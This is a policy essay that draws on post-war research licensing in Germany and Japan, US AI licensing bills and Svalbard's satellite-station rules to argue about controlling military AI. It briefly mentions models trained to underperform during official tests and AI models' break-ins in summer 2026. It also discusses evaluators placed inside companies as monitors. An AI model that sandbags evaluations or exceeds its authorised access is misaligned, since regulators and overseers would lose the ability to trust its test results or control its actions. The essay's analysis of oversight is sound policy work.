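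Syria shows how much of a weapons programme can go undeclared. Under Bashar al-Assad, it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared 26 sites. Since his government fell in December 2024, the OPCW has received information that more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026). Inspectors visited 19 sites between March 2025 and early January 2026, only four of which Syria had declared. In August 2025, the OPCW learned of another location from experts who had worked on chemical weapons for Assad. It held undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026).

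## Licensing research: occupied Germany and Japan, and proposals for AI

Licensing requires a developer to get permission before starting work, whereas inspections usually happen after the work has begun. After the Second World War, the Allies used licences to control research throughout occupied Germany and Japan. Several proposals in Congress would require a few large AI developers to pass tests or get approval for their models, though none of these proposals deals mainly with weapons.

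### What Law No. 25 banned

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each ran a zone of occupied Germany, and they made joint decisions in the Allied Control Council. In April 1946 their commanders signed the Control Council's *Law No. 25 Control of Scientific Research*. The law dissolved Germany's military research organisations and divided all other research by subject and by how close it was to practical use.

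Applied research meant turning a discovery into an industrial process, improving an existing process, or testing prototypes. Fundamental research meant looking for new knowledge. Schedule A listed the subjects that worried the Allies most, including applied nuclear physics, aircraft engines, rockets, shipbuilding and underwater acoustics. Schedule B listed subjects on which applied research required permission.

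| Subject | Applied research | Fundamental research |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or primarily military | Banned | Banned |
| Schedule A | Banned | Allowed after written notice |
| Schedule B | Allowed with the zone commander's written permission | Allowed |
| Everything else | Allowed after written notice | Allowed |

Even for the allowed work, universities and companies had to use an establishment that the zone commander had authorised.

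Law No. 25 also banned any fundamental research that needed an installation so large or unusual that it would be valuable for applied military research. A physicist could study airflow on paper but might not be allowed to use a large wind tunnel. Proposals to regulate AI by the amount of computing used in training rest on a similar idea, since officials can see a large building more easily than they can judge a scientist's intentions. But the same rule, applied literally to AI, would shut every leading developer's data centres, because a cluster that can train a general-purpose model is also valuable for weapons research. An AI law would have to license such clusters instead of banning them.

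Every four months, each establishment had to send the zone commander a technical report with enough data for a competent person to check the results. The report had to list every problem under study, its possible applications, the person in charge and the source of funding. California's SB 53, by comparison, requires "a short and plain statement" of what went wrong. Disclosing the source of funding is especially useful because a scientist can describe a military project in civilian terms but may find it harder to explain why an arms maker is paying for it. The commander could also demand the accounts and a full list of equipment, and could send inspectors.

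The head of an establishment and the head of each unit within it were both responsible for compliance, so neither could put all the blame on the other. Most violations carried prison or hard labour. In serious cases a military court could impose hard labour for life or the death penalty, and it could dissolve the organisation and confiscate its property.

The law removed senior scientists who had been active Nazis, but it did not dismiss anyone solely for past weapons work. Many people who knew how to build weapons therefore stayed in German laboratories, and the Allies relied on registering staff and reading their reports.

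### One physicist's paperwork

The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951) is an almost 500-page index of the reports that laboratories in the US zone and the US sector of Berlin filed for 1946 to 1948. Entry BS-76 is for a Berlin laboratory whose only listed researcher was Justus Petri, a physicist who worked on theoretical atomic physics and meteorology.

Petri had to apply for authorisation, describe his rooms and equipment, and complete a sheet of personal details. His meteorology was probably fundamental research, which needed no further notice. His atomic physics was also fundamental, but because it was close to nuclear physics, a Schedule A subject, he would probably have had to describe the project and its potential uses before he began. Every four months he had to report what he had done and what he proposed to do next. He could not have got permission to help design a reactor, because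 that was applied nuclear physics.

This gave the Americans a good record, but only of what Petri chose to report. If a theorist had worked out something of military value and left it off the form, inspectors would have had very little to find. AI researchers are easier to supervise in this respect because they need chips to test most of their ideas.

Another Berlin laboratory in the index worked on electrical measurements of biological materials and on improving antennas. Better antennas help both radio listeners and radar operators. Schedule A banned applied research on radio waves for certain purposes, so the legality of the work could depend on what the antenna was for. Most entries look much less threatening. One laboratory made fingernail preparations, another extracted potash and cellulose from papyrus, and a university institute studied rigor mortis in fish. They all needed authorisation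 because the law had no minimum size, and the military government had to handle their reports.

The reports also had uses beyond disarmament. The State Department and the US Army collected them. The CIA indexed them by laboratory and key staff, classified the index as secret, and offered the full set on loan from its library. An AI developer that files detailed reports on its unreleased research could expect similar interest from intelligence agencies. A licensing law would need to specify who else in the government may read the reports and for what purposes.

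### Japan moves from monthly reports to annual ones

Controls on research began more strictly in Japan than in Germany and loosened sooner. On 22 September 1945, General Douglas MacArthur's headquarters issued SCAPIN 47, a directive that required laboratories to report monthly on each project and its results. It also banned research on unstable radioactive elements. That November, American soldiers destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for research in physics and medicine. American scientists protested, and the US War Department admitted it had made a mistake.

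Japanese laboratories had to report only twice a year from May 1946, and once a year under the Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers' *Annual Report of Research* (1949). By then the report served as the licence. A laboratory that filed one could continue its projects and start any new ones it had listed, unless they were on prohibited subjects. It had to request separate approval only in doubtful cases. Most Japanese scientists could therefore carry on unless somebody objected, whereas German scientists working on Schedule B subjects had to wait for approval.

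The Japanese form included questions about why a laboratory had abandoned a project and whether government agencies or companies expected to use the results of a new one. Both questions would suit AI developers. A company that stops work on a drone-control model should be able to say what happened to the model and the people who built it.

In a memo attached to the 1949 directive, officials wrote that reading reports and making occasional inspections was the most practical way to watch Japanese research. They praised the scientists' "excellent cooperation" over three years and concluded that close surveillance was no longer necessary. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the officials were judging their own system, largely from reports the scientists had written. They were probably right, since no secret Japanese weapons programme from those years has come to light. But foreign troops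 occupied the country and its economy was in ruins, so reporting accounts for only part of the scientists' compliance.

### Valves, ships and spare capacity

By about 1951, the Western Allies were also making their controls in West Germany more selective. The instructions of the Intergovernmental Study Group on Germany covered electronic valves, the glass tubes that amplified signals before transistors replaced them. Both household radios and radar sets needed valves, so a total ban would have badly hurt civilian industry.

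The Allies sorted the valves by measured performance. To go on the permitted list, a valve had to be rated to give off no more than 50 watts of heat at its anode, the part that collects the current. Its ratio of output to input power at frequencies of 250 megahertz and above, which are useful for radar, also had to be no more than half its best ratio at ordinary frequencies. A maker needed a licence for any valve on neither the permitted nor the prohibited list. Officials were normally to grant it unless they had reason to believe the valves were for "an unauthorised military requirement".

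This is probably a better model for AI than Law No. 25. Larkfield, the invented drone-software company, could freely sell any model that scored below a set level on tests of hacking and weapons design. Above that level it would need a licence, and officials would have to give a reason for refusing one. The main difficulty is that an AI developer, unlike a valve maker, can train its product to perform badly when officials test it. The presumption in the applicant's favour also helps a developer that cheats carefully, because officials who have no evidence for refusing a licence must grant it.

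The same agreement restricted features of merchant ships that could make them useful in war, such as unusually long range, oversized generators or a large clear deck. It restricted a feature only if it went beyond normal commercial practice and the Allies' Military Security Board considered it a threat. Regulators could treat delivery drones similarly, by asking why a parcel company needs drones that can fly in tight formation without a satellite signal.

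The most useful rule for AI concerned white phosphorus, which has industrial uses but is also an incendiary weapon. The Allies told officials to look favourably on new factories whose capacity was "not unreasonably out of proportion to estimated requirements". Licensing capacity in this way would cover the open version of Tom Davidson's drone story, in which a company converts ordinary factories at the last moment, whereas weapons bans miss it. If Larkfield sells about 7,000 drones a year and wants a plant that can make a million, the licensing office can ask who will buy them before construction starts. Larkfield could answer with an optimistic sales forecast, which might be right in an AI boom.

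### How the controls ended

The Soviet Union broke Law No. 25 soon after signing it. The law banned applied rocket research, but German engineers kept developing rockets for the Soviet army around Nordhausen, in the Soviet zone. In October 1946 the Soviet authorities moved more than 2,000 German specialists and their families' belongings to the Soviet Union. Historians think they did this partly because they feared that the other Allies would discover weapons work in the Soviet zone. The Allies wanted to end weapons research in Germany, but they also wanted its results. The United States recruited German weapons scientists too, including Wernher von Braun's rocket team.

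In May 1949 the Western Allies granted West Germany limited self-government. They kept their powers over disarmament, including "related fields of scientific research", and left earlier occupation laws in force until the Allies repealed or amended them, according to the Federal Register's *Occupation Statute* (1949). The historian David Cassidy traced how American policy shifted from restraining German science to helping rebuild it.

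The Cold War then gave the Allies a reason to want German arms. The instructions on valves also let officials approve NATO countries' orders for some military goods that German firms otherwise could not make, and provided for a review once the country agreed to contribute to Western defence. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955, when the occupation ended. The controls had lasted about nine years, and the Allies gave them up because they wanted a German army. A government that licenses military AI could likewise drop its limits if it came to want the capabilities they restrict, and inspection would not prevent this.

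The harm the controls did to civilian science is hard to separate from the effects of bombing, poverty and emigration. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, but West Germany's first research reactor did not start until 1957, two years after the controls ended. The historian Takashi Nishiyama found that many of Japan's wartime aircraft engineers moved to the national railways, where they helped develop the bullet train that opened in 1964. One of them, Tadanao Miki, had designed a rocket-powered suicide plane for the navy. The ban on aircraft work therefore improved Japan's railways, but the engineers still knew how to design aircraft.

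### Three proposals in Congress

In 2023 OpenAI openly supported licences for powerful AI models, but the US government later turned against regulation that might slow AI development, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in summer 2026 revived interest in licensing. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and that audits should be mandatory and independent.

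*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
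| Main check | Outside assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Tests against government standards before in-house use or release |
| Who assesses | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revision of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

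Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system for models. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would largely put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, that practice began in June, when President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The government then used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from the public, and asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. A legal technology firm sued over the controls on Anthropic, and members of Congress from both parties asked what the legal basis was. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider.

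A developer could reasonably prefer a statutory licence to case-by-case decisions by an administration, which can approve one company's model and hold back a rival's similar one. A statute can at least set out the tests, the deadline and the route of appeal.

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the assessors of AI models instead of the models themselves. An assessor would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and get its testing methods approved. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give assessors a reason to be strict, whereas METR now depends on its donors and reputation for that incentive. The outside assessments would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least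 $10 billion of AI spending over three years, so a start-up would not have to pay for them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan published a summary of her revision of the bill on 19 November but had not released the new text a week later.

Of the proposals for AI, the SAFE AI Act would intervene most in a company's internal work. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. The Act would use government evaluators as monitors, and they would test models before the company itself could use them. The regulator could also require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,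 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the law would include due process for developers and civil penalties.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. In Forethought's scenario, a company's AI workforce does a decade of weapons research in months, so an 18-month delay may be far too long.

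Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving government some of the same powers. On 30 November he called for risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model, government authority to block unsafe models, and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar thinks this is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI rather than license it.

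### Whether the proposals cover weapons work

The FRONTIER Act's July text comes close to covering some military capabilities. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in one incident. The model has to contribute in one of several listed ways, which include giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, but do not include helping someone design a conventional missile.

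A drone swarm might meet the definition, which includes a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight" and does something that would be murder if a person did it. Larkfield's drones would probably qualify if they chose and killed their own targets. If the chief executive approved each target himself, a case Congress presumably did not have in mind, Larkfield could argue that the drones did not qualify because a human was overseeing the killing.

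The bill also deals sensibly with the fact that retraining an existing model for targeting takes very little computing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts the original training run as well as later modifications. A small military version of a large general model would therefore still count as a frontier model.

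But the definition also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, as California's law does. AI for a lawful domestic surveillance programme or automated army could fall outside the bill, so the bill would give little protection to people who fear a president more than a company.

The MONITOR Act requires approval when a company releases a model, but someone planning a private army would never release the model that ran it. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers systems that companies offer to others, so a system that Larkfield kept for itself would be exempt.

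The SAFE AI Act does better here because its tests apply to in-house use. Hashim and colleagues mention no separate rule on weapons, but an evaluator working inside Larkfield might notice that a model is designing munitions. The Act's limits on the growth of capabilities would also slow the sudden jump in research that makes Davidson's scenario possible. The liability rules would help less because they cover actions that a developer did not intend, and an executive who sends out armed drones intends the drones' actions.

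Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes to license AI companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. They would have to seek reapproval every ten years, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Chartered companies could not own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.

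Jayapal's framework is mainly about market power, but a charter could also forbid an AI developer from owning arms makers or robot factories. That would stop the open version of the drone scenario earlier than any test of a model could. But it would also block much legitimate business, and having Congress vote on each large company would encourage lobbying and revenge.

### The case against licensing

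Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in 2023 that licensing AI would be neither feasible nor effective. Training keeps getting cheaper, so more people will be able to build a given model. A licence does not stop developers who ignore it, and finding them all would take very intrusive surveillance of computing. They also warned that licences would concentrate the industry in a few companies, leaving everyone dependent on the same few models and their flaws. They preferred to strengthen defences at the points attackers would target.

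The first argument is strongest for hacking. Once a capable model's weights are public, a government cannot recall them, and an attacker needs no factory to use them. A licence can still give defenders time, as Anthropic's partners had when they used Mythos to repair their own software. How much time they would get is uncertain, but it will be less if training costs fall quickly.

Armed force is harder to hide from a licensing authority than AI research. A hobbyist may be able to hide a model on a laptop but cannot easily hide 10,000 drones, the factory that makes them and the parts suppliers. A licence to combine AI development with armed force would apply to few companies, all large enough to find.

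With fewer AI developers, a government would have fewer potential private armies to watch, but each developer would be richer and harder to refuse. The army would also have fewer competing suppliers, and Forethought considers competition among suppliers an important protection against secret loyalties. Licensing particular activities, such as connecting a model to weapons, reduces competition less than licensing entry to the whole industry.

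The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that one proposed approval system would bind developers only as far as the government's testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government might test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Five companies would be easier to oversee than the hundreds of laboratories that filed reports in occupied Germany, but each may soon have more AI systems doing research than Germany had scientists. If every report had to list every problem under study, as Law No. 25 required, the regulator would receive more than it could review. It would have to license whole categories of work and check samples of the records.

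The hardest objection to answer is that licensing would give the government more power over developers. When Anthropic refused two military uses, the Pentagon could cut it out of defence work but could not close the rest of its business. An administration that also controlled the company's licences could threaten to close it, or make "any lawful use" a condition of approval. Congress could forbid such conditions, set a deadline for each decision and let judges review refusals. The First Amendment may require some of these safeguards anyway. Congress could also give the decision to a commission whose members the president cannot easily dismiss, although the Supreme Court has become sceptical of such protections. A determined president could still abuse licensing, but these measures would make the abuse slower and easier to see.

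### The NSA's request on cryptography

The US government has also tried to restrict research by asking companies to limit it. In early December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their research on cryptography. heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the agency asked them to confine such work to tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with it. It cites a *Financial Times* report that the request followed a discovery other than the theoretical one Anthropic had just published. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but said there was no immediate danger.

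A model that can break codes is a military capability, because codes protect military communications as well as bank transfers. But the work is also mathematics, and researchers may be able to do all of it on the same chips that run their ordinary products, so it would have been hard to classify under Law No. 25.

On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement but did not announce a pause. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), they also argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser raised a similar objection that month in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*.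 She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

Their argument is persuasive if foreign researchers are close behind, since defenders then need to know about the weaknesses soon. If foreign researchers are years behind, a pause would give banks and governments time to replace their encryption before anyone could attack it. The NSA may know more than the companies do about how far behind foreign researchers are. But it has its own reason to keep the research within a small circle, because a weakness that few people know about is valuable to an agency that breaks codes.

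The NSA was involved in earlier efforts to control cryptography research. In 1978 the US government put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, but withdrew it after a public outcry. In 1981 a study group of academics and NSA representatives recommended that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers before publication. Davida, who was a member, dissented. Researchers could ignore the agency's advice, and public work on cryptography flourished.

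OpenAI and Anthropic are in a more awkward position than those academics, because the government buys from them and regulates them as well as reading their work. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk nine months earlier for refusing the department's terms. A licensing law would have required the NSA to make its case to someone else. Without one, the companies have to guess what consequences a refusal might have.

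## Territories closed to military use: Svalbard, Antarctica and Åland

The Allies imposed research controls on defeated countries and dropped them within a decade. A few territories have stayed closed to most military use for much longer, mainly because the governments involved agreed to this. Svalbard is the most useful example for AI, because Norway applies the ban there to a commercial company that handles data for customers around the world.

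### Article 9 of the Svalbard Treaty

Svalbard lies about halfway between Norway's northern coast and the North Pole. A treaty signed in Paris in 1920 gave Norway sovereignty over it, but under Article 9 Norway may not build fortifications there or allow a naval base, and the islands "may never be used for warlike purposes". The treaty provides for no inspectors or reports, so a government that suspects a violation can do little except complain to Norway.

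Article 9 does not keep all military forces out of Svalbard. Norwegian warships and coast guard vessels visit the islands, and Russia objects. Chacko's *Amid hidden militarization charges, Norway rejects Svalbard satellite station’s military use* reports that Russia's foreign ministry complained of "hidden militarization" in November 2021. Its examples included coast guard patrols, military transport planes at the airport, and a satellite station that could do military as well as civilian work. Norway defended a frigate's visit by saying it had to be able to protect its sovereignty there. It has been stricter with its allies. High North News' *US Military Aircraft Not Allowed to Land in Svalbard* reports that the Norwegian foreign ministry refused a US request to land a military aircraft on the islands.

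Armies wanted data from Svalbard long before satellites existed. During the Second World War, Germany set up secret weather stations there because Arctic weather data helped its forecasters predict conditions over Europe. The crew of the last station surrendered in September 1945, about four months after the rest of the German forces. Thermometers are civilian equipment, but their readings helped Germany plan military operations.

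### A licence for every satellite

The station Russia complained about is SvalSat, near the town of Longyearbyen. Kongsberg Satellite Services (KSAT), a company part-owned by the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg, has run it since 1997. A satellite in a low polar orbit circles the Earth about 14 times a day, and most ground stations can reach it on only a few of those circuits. SvalSat is so far north that it can reach the satellite on every circuit. Its customers include the European Space Agency, NASA and the US weather agency NOAA.

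Anyone on the Norwegian mainland may receive satellite signals without a licence, according to *Satellite communication* by the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom). But on Svalbard, Nkom's *Regulation concerning satellite earth stations on Svalbard* (2017) requires a company to have one licence for its earth station and another for each satellite that the station sends data to or receives data from. Ordinary consumer equipment, such as a television dish, is exempt.

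The regulation bans contact with any satellite used for functions "specifically for military purposes". It also bans contact with a satellite, even a civilian one, if its data goes only to military users or is mainly intended for military use.

Even a military satellite may use a Svalbard ground station in an emergency, when it has technical trouble and its operator needs to reach it from there. The station must tell Nkom immediately and may not download data from the satellite's cameras or other instruments. This exception is sensible because it can save an expensive satellite without giving its owner new intelligence. Rules barring an AI developer from military work could similarly let it warn an army about a security flaw in software the army already uses.

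Before Nkom licenses contact with a satellite, it sends the application and its own technical assessment to the justice and foreign ministries, which also have a say in the decision. The foreign ministry is involved because the wrong licence could put Norway in breach of the treaty. Nkom says the system exists partly to avoid doubt about Norway's compliance.

### Checking where the antennas pointed

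KSAT must record every satellite pass in which a movable antenna sends or receives data, along with the commands that steered the antenna, and keep the records for at least two years. It must also show Nkom every year that it has obeyed the bans on military use. Inspectors have a right to unimpeded access to the station.

Nkom's *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard* (2020), a report on inspections in autumn 2019, explains how officials check stations' antenna logs. Suppose a station logs that its antenna followed a weather satellite from 10:02 to 10:13. The US government publishes the orbits of most satellites, so Nkom can calculate where the satellite was in the sky at each moment. If it was below the horizon or the antenna was pointing somewhere else, the log is wrong and the antenna may have been communicating with a different satellite.

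In 2019 inspectors copied a random selection of logs covering 45 antenna systems at SvalSat. Stations with movable antennas now send their logs to Nkom every day, and software checks them automatically, according to Nkom's *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis* (2026). The daily logs make inspections less dependent on travel. In June 2020 officials did most of their checks remotely because of the pandemic, according to Nkom's *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis* (2020).

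Norway also inspects the Russian stations at Barentsburg, a Russian mining settlement on Svalbard. In April 2025 inspectors reached the harbour but could not inspect one station because of the weather on the mountain, according to Nkom's *Tilsyn med satellittjordstasjoner på Svalbard og i Antarktis* (2025). They returned in October and found nothing wrong. Norway is a NATO member, but more than three years into the war in Ukraine, Russian staff were still showing its inspectors round while they checked the antennas against American orbit data.

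The violations that Nkom found were all at KSAT's stations. The table includes TrollSat, KSAT's station in Antarctica, where Norway applies nearly identical rules.

| Inspection | Station | Contact without a valid licence |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | SvalSat | ICEYE-X4 and ICEYE-X5 from 27 June (licensed 30 September); GRUS-1 from 11 March (licensed 4 July) |
| April 2025 | SvalSat | One pass after a licence had expired; two passes of a satellite that had no licence |
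| October 2025 | SvalSat | Three violations |
| November 2025 | TrollSat | Four violations |

KSAT applied for licences for the two ICEYE satellites only after Nkom warned that it would stop the contact. It applied for GRUS-1 nearly three months after it began using the satellite. In December 2025 it had to pay a 250,000-kroner fine for unlawfully contacting one satellite from Svalbard. The following April, Nkom announced that it planned to impose a much larger fine over five more satellites, according to Digi.no's *Nkom*. KSAT said that its internal procedures had been inadequate while its traffic was growing, and that Nkom had since approved the licences.

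This looks like careless paperwork. Nkom did not say that any of these satellites was military, and the evidence came largely from KSAT's own records. A company that wanted to hide a contact would have left it out of the log or added a false entry. Faking an entry would not be hard, because the company could work out the right antenna movements from the same public orbit data that Nkom uses. Nkom's visits would probably not expose the fake, since it announces them about two or three weeks ahead. A sealed sensor on each antenna, reporting directly to the regulator, would be much harder to fool.

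Some antennas are fixed and always point at the same satellite, so their operators keep no steering logs. Inspectors simply look at them.

### Two refusals and 42 licences

In 2022 Nkom refused to let SvalSat serve two satellites, one American and one Turkish. Chacko, citing the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, says these were Nkom's first refusals in more than ten years. The American satellite, RROCI, was designed to photograph clouds, much as NOAA's satellites do, but the US Air Force was paying for it and the company behind it said the goal was to advance military technology. The Turkish satellite, IMECE, took detailed pictures of the ground for both civilian and military users. Nkom considered it a direct continuation of an earlier project, Göktürk, which had a stated military purpose.

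Nkom therefore considered who paid for a satellite and where the project came from, as well as what its camera could do. That was easy in these cases because the Americans and the Turks had been open about their military connections. Chacko paraphrases the rule as a ban on satellites used "solely" for military purposes, but the regulation says "specifically", which could also cover a satellite with a few civilian customers.

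The rules have been harder to apply to Chinese satellites. Citing documents obtained from Nkom, *Newsweek* reported in April 2026 that KSAT held licences to communicate with 42 satellites belonging to Chang Guang Satellite Technology. Newsmax's *NATO-Linked Firm Servicing Chinese Satellites* (2026) relays the report and calls Chang Guang China's largest commercial satellite company. The US State Department says the company has directly supported Houthi attacks on American interests and "retains close ties to the government and military". The United States and the European Union have both sanctioned it.

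According to The Insider's *Норвежская оборонная компания получила лицензию на обслуживание спутников китайской компании*, KSAT's licence applications in 2021 and September 2023 declared much milder uses, including farming, forestry, mapping and town planning. The licences run until 2028. Defence24's *NATO defence contractor will service Chinese military satellites* quotes John Strand, a Danish telecoms consultant, calling the application itself "absurd" and reports his accusation that these are spy satellites.

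KSAT would not discuss its customers but said the planned fine had nothing to do with Chang Guang. Norwegian officials have not publicly said that the licences broke any rule. A licence also does not prove that SvalSat ever contacted the satellites. Nkom could check this in its logs, but the public cannot.

Nkom could hardly have verified the declared uses from Norway, because the same picture of a port can help a shipping company plan a route or help the Houthis attack a ship. American intelligence may know who received Chang Guang's pictures, but a telecoms regulator has little more than the application form. The sanctions should at least have prompted Nkom to reconsider, since the regulation lets it end a satellite licence by written notice.

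### Civilian images that armies buy later

Even an honest declaration can go out of date. Suppose a crop-monitoring satellite photographs a field next to an air base and transmits the picture through SvalSat. Two years later, a defence ministry buys the picture from the satellite company's archive. The military now has an image that passed through Svalbard, even though the antenna log is accurate and the licence is valid.

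Bård Wormdal, a journalist at NRK, argued in a 2011 book that armed forces were using data from Norway's polar stations in ways that broke the treaties. But if any later military use counts as a violation, SvalSat would have to turn away most companies that photograph the Earth, since many of them have military customers. It might also have to turn away NOAA, because American forces use its weather data.

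Geir Ulfstein, a Norwegian international lawyer who published a book on the Svalbard Treaty in 1995, reads Article 9 more narrowly. It forbids "warlike" use, and not everything useful to an armed force is warlike. On this reading, a defence ministry could probably use an old image to update its maps, but a station that sent fresh images to officers choosing bombing targets would be much harder to justify. This distinction is difficult to apply because the station does the same thing in both cases, and whether its use is warlike depends on what others do with the images elsewhere.

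The Norwegian regulation falls between these positions because it applies a test based on the main purpose of the data. A satellite company that sold 70% of its images to farmers and insurers and 30% to an army would probably pass, but it would probably fail if a war reversed those shares. The satellite's orbit and the antennas' movements would stay the same, so KSAT would have to learn about the change from its customer. The regulation requires KSAT to document its compliance every year, but on the purpose of the data it can do little more than pass on what satellite owners say.

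One remedy would be to make satellite owners report each year what share of their data went to armed forces, and to let Nkom audit their sales. Licences could also be shorter than five years, because a company's customers can change within weeks.

A ground station like KSAT's can pass on data without anyone looking at the pictures, but an AI developer's computers have to process each request, so its filters can catch someone who asks for help with an air strike. Later use of an answer is as hard to track as later use of an archived photograph. A customer could ask for a route-planning program for delivery drones and give it to an army the next day. For a civilian model, a regulator could probably enforce nothing stricter than a rule based on main purpose. A rule against any later military use would make nearly every developer a violator, and officials could then choose which of them to punish.

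### Antarctica

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. This ban is broader than Svalbard's ban on warlike use, so Ulfstein's argument would be weaker for TrollSat.

The Antarctic Treaty allows soldiers and military equipment in Antarctica for research or other peaceful work. Several countries rely on their armed forces to fly in supplies. Each government must give the other parties advance notice of its expeditions, its stations, and any military personnel or equipment it plans to send. A transport plane carrying air force personnel is therefore suspicious only if the government hasn't announced it.

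Each of the 29 countries that currently have full voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty can appoint its own inspectors. They have full access at any time to every station in Antarctica and to ships and aircraft loading or unloading there, and they can also observe from the air. They do not need another country's permission, a vote or any evidence of a violation.

Governments made the first Antarctic inspections in 1963 and have carried out dozens since, whereas no government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. One reason is that inspecting an Antarctic station doesn't imply an accusation. Countries inspect the stations of friendly countries as well as rivals, and much of what they report concerns fuel storage and waste. Another reason is that governments have less to hide in a research station than in a chemical plant, so they gave up less by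 agreeing to inspections.

Inspections in Antarctica are still infrequent because the distances are enormous and the season is short. An inspector at a foreign station can see a satellite dish and ask what it is for, but can't see who uses the signal. Norway's daily logs from TrollSat give much better evidence of this, although other countries have to trust Norway to read them honestly.

For AI, the most useful part of the Antarctic system is the right of several governments to inspect without making an accusation. If allied countries could each send inspectors to a developer's data centres, one government could not easily hide the fact that a company was building weapons for it. The risk of spying would be much greater than in Antarctica, though, because the stations there hold few commercial secrets.

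### Åland

Åland is a Swedish-speaking island group that belongs to Finland and lies between it and Sweden. Britain and France destroyed Russia's fortress there in 1854, during the Crimean War, and made Russia promise in 1856 not to fortify the islands again. Russia broke the promise during the First World War. In 1921 the League of Nations decided that Åland should stay with newly independent Finland but govern itself, and ten states signed a convention to keep it demilitarised and neutral.

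The Åland convention bans military bases and, with a few exceptions, the presence of armed forces. Finland may send troops temporarily to restore order and may let a small number of warships visit. The convention also forbids making, importing or transporting weapons on the islands. A private arms factory would therefore be illegal even if the Finnish government approved of it. The Svalbard treaty has no clause that covers manufacturers so explicitly.

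The 1921 Åland convention did not set up a permanent inspectorate. A 1940 treaty with Finland gave the Soviet Union a consulate on Åland and the right to check that the islands stayed demilitarised, an arrangement Russia inherited. Russia has the strongest interest in checking but never joined the convention, so it relies on the 1940 treaty. Many Finns have wanted the consulate closed since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

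Finland fortified Åland during the Second World War and removed the defences afterwards, but the islands' demilitarised status survived in law, and Finland kept it when it joined NATO in 2023. Finland, Sweden and Russia have each had a reason to support it. Sweden did not want foreign guns so close to Stockholm, Russia did not want an enemy base near the route to St Petersburg, and Finland avoided a quarrel with both. The islanders also came to see demilitarisation as part of their identity, alongside self-government and their language. Several overlapping treaties make it difficult for any one country to end the arrangement alone.

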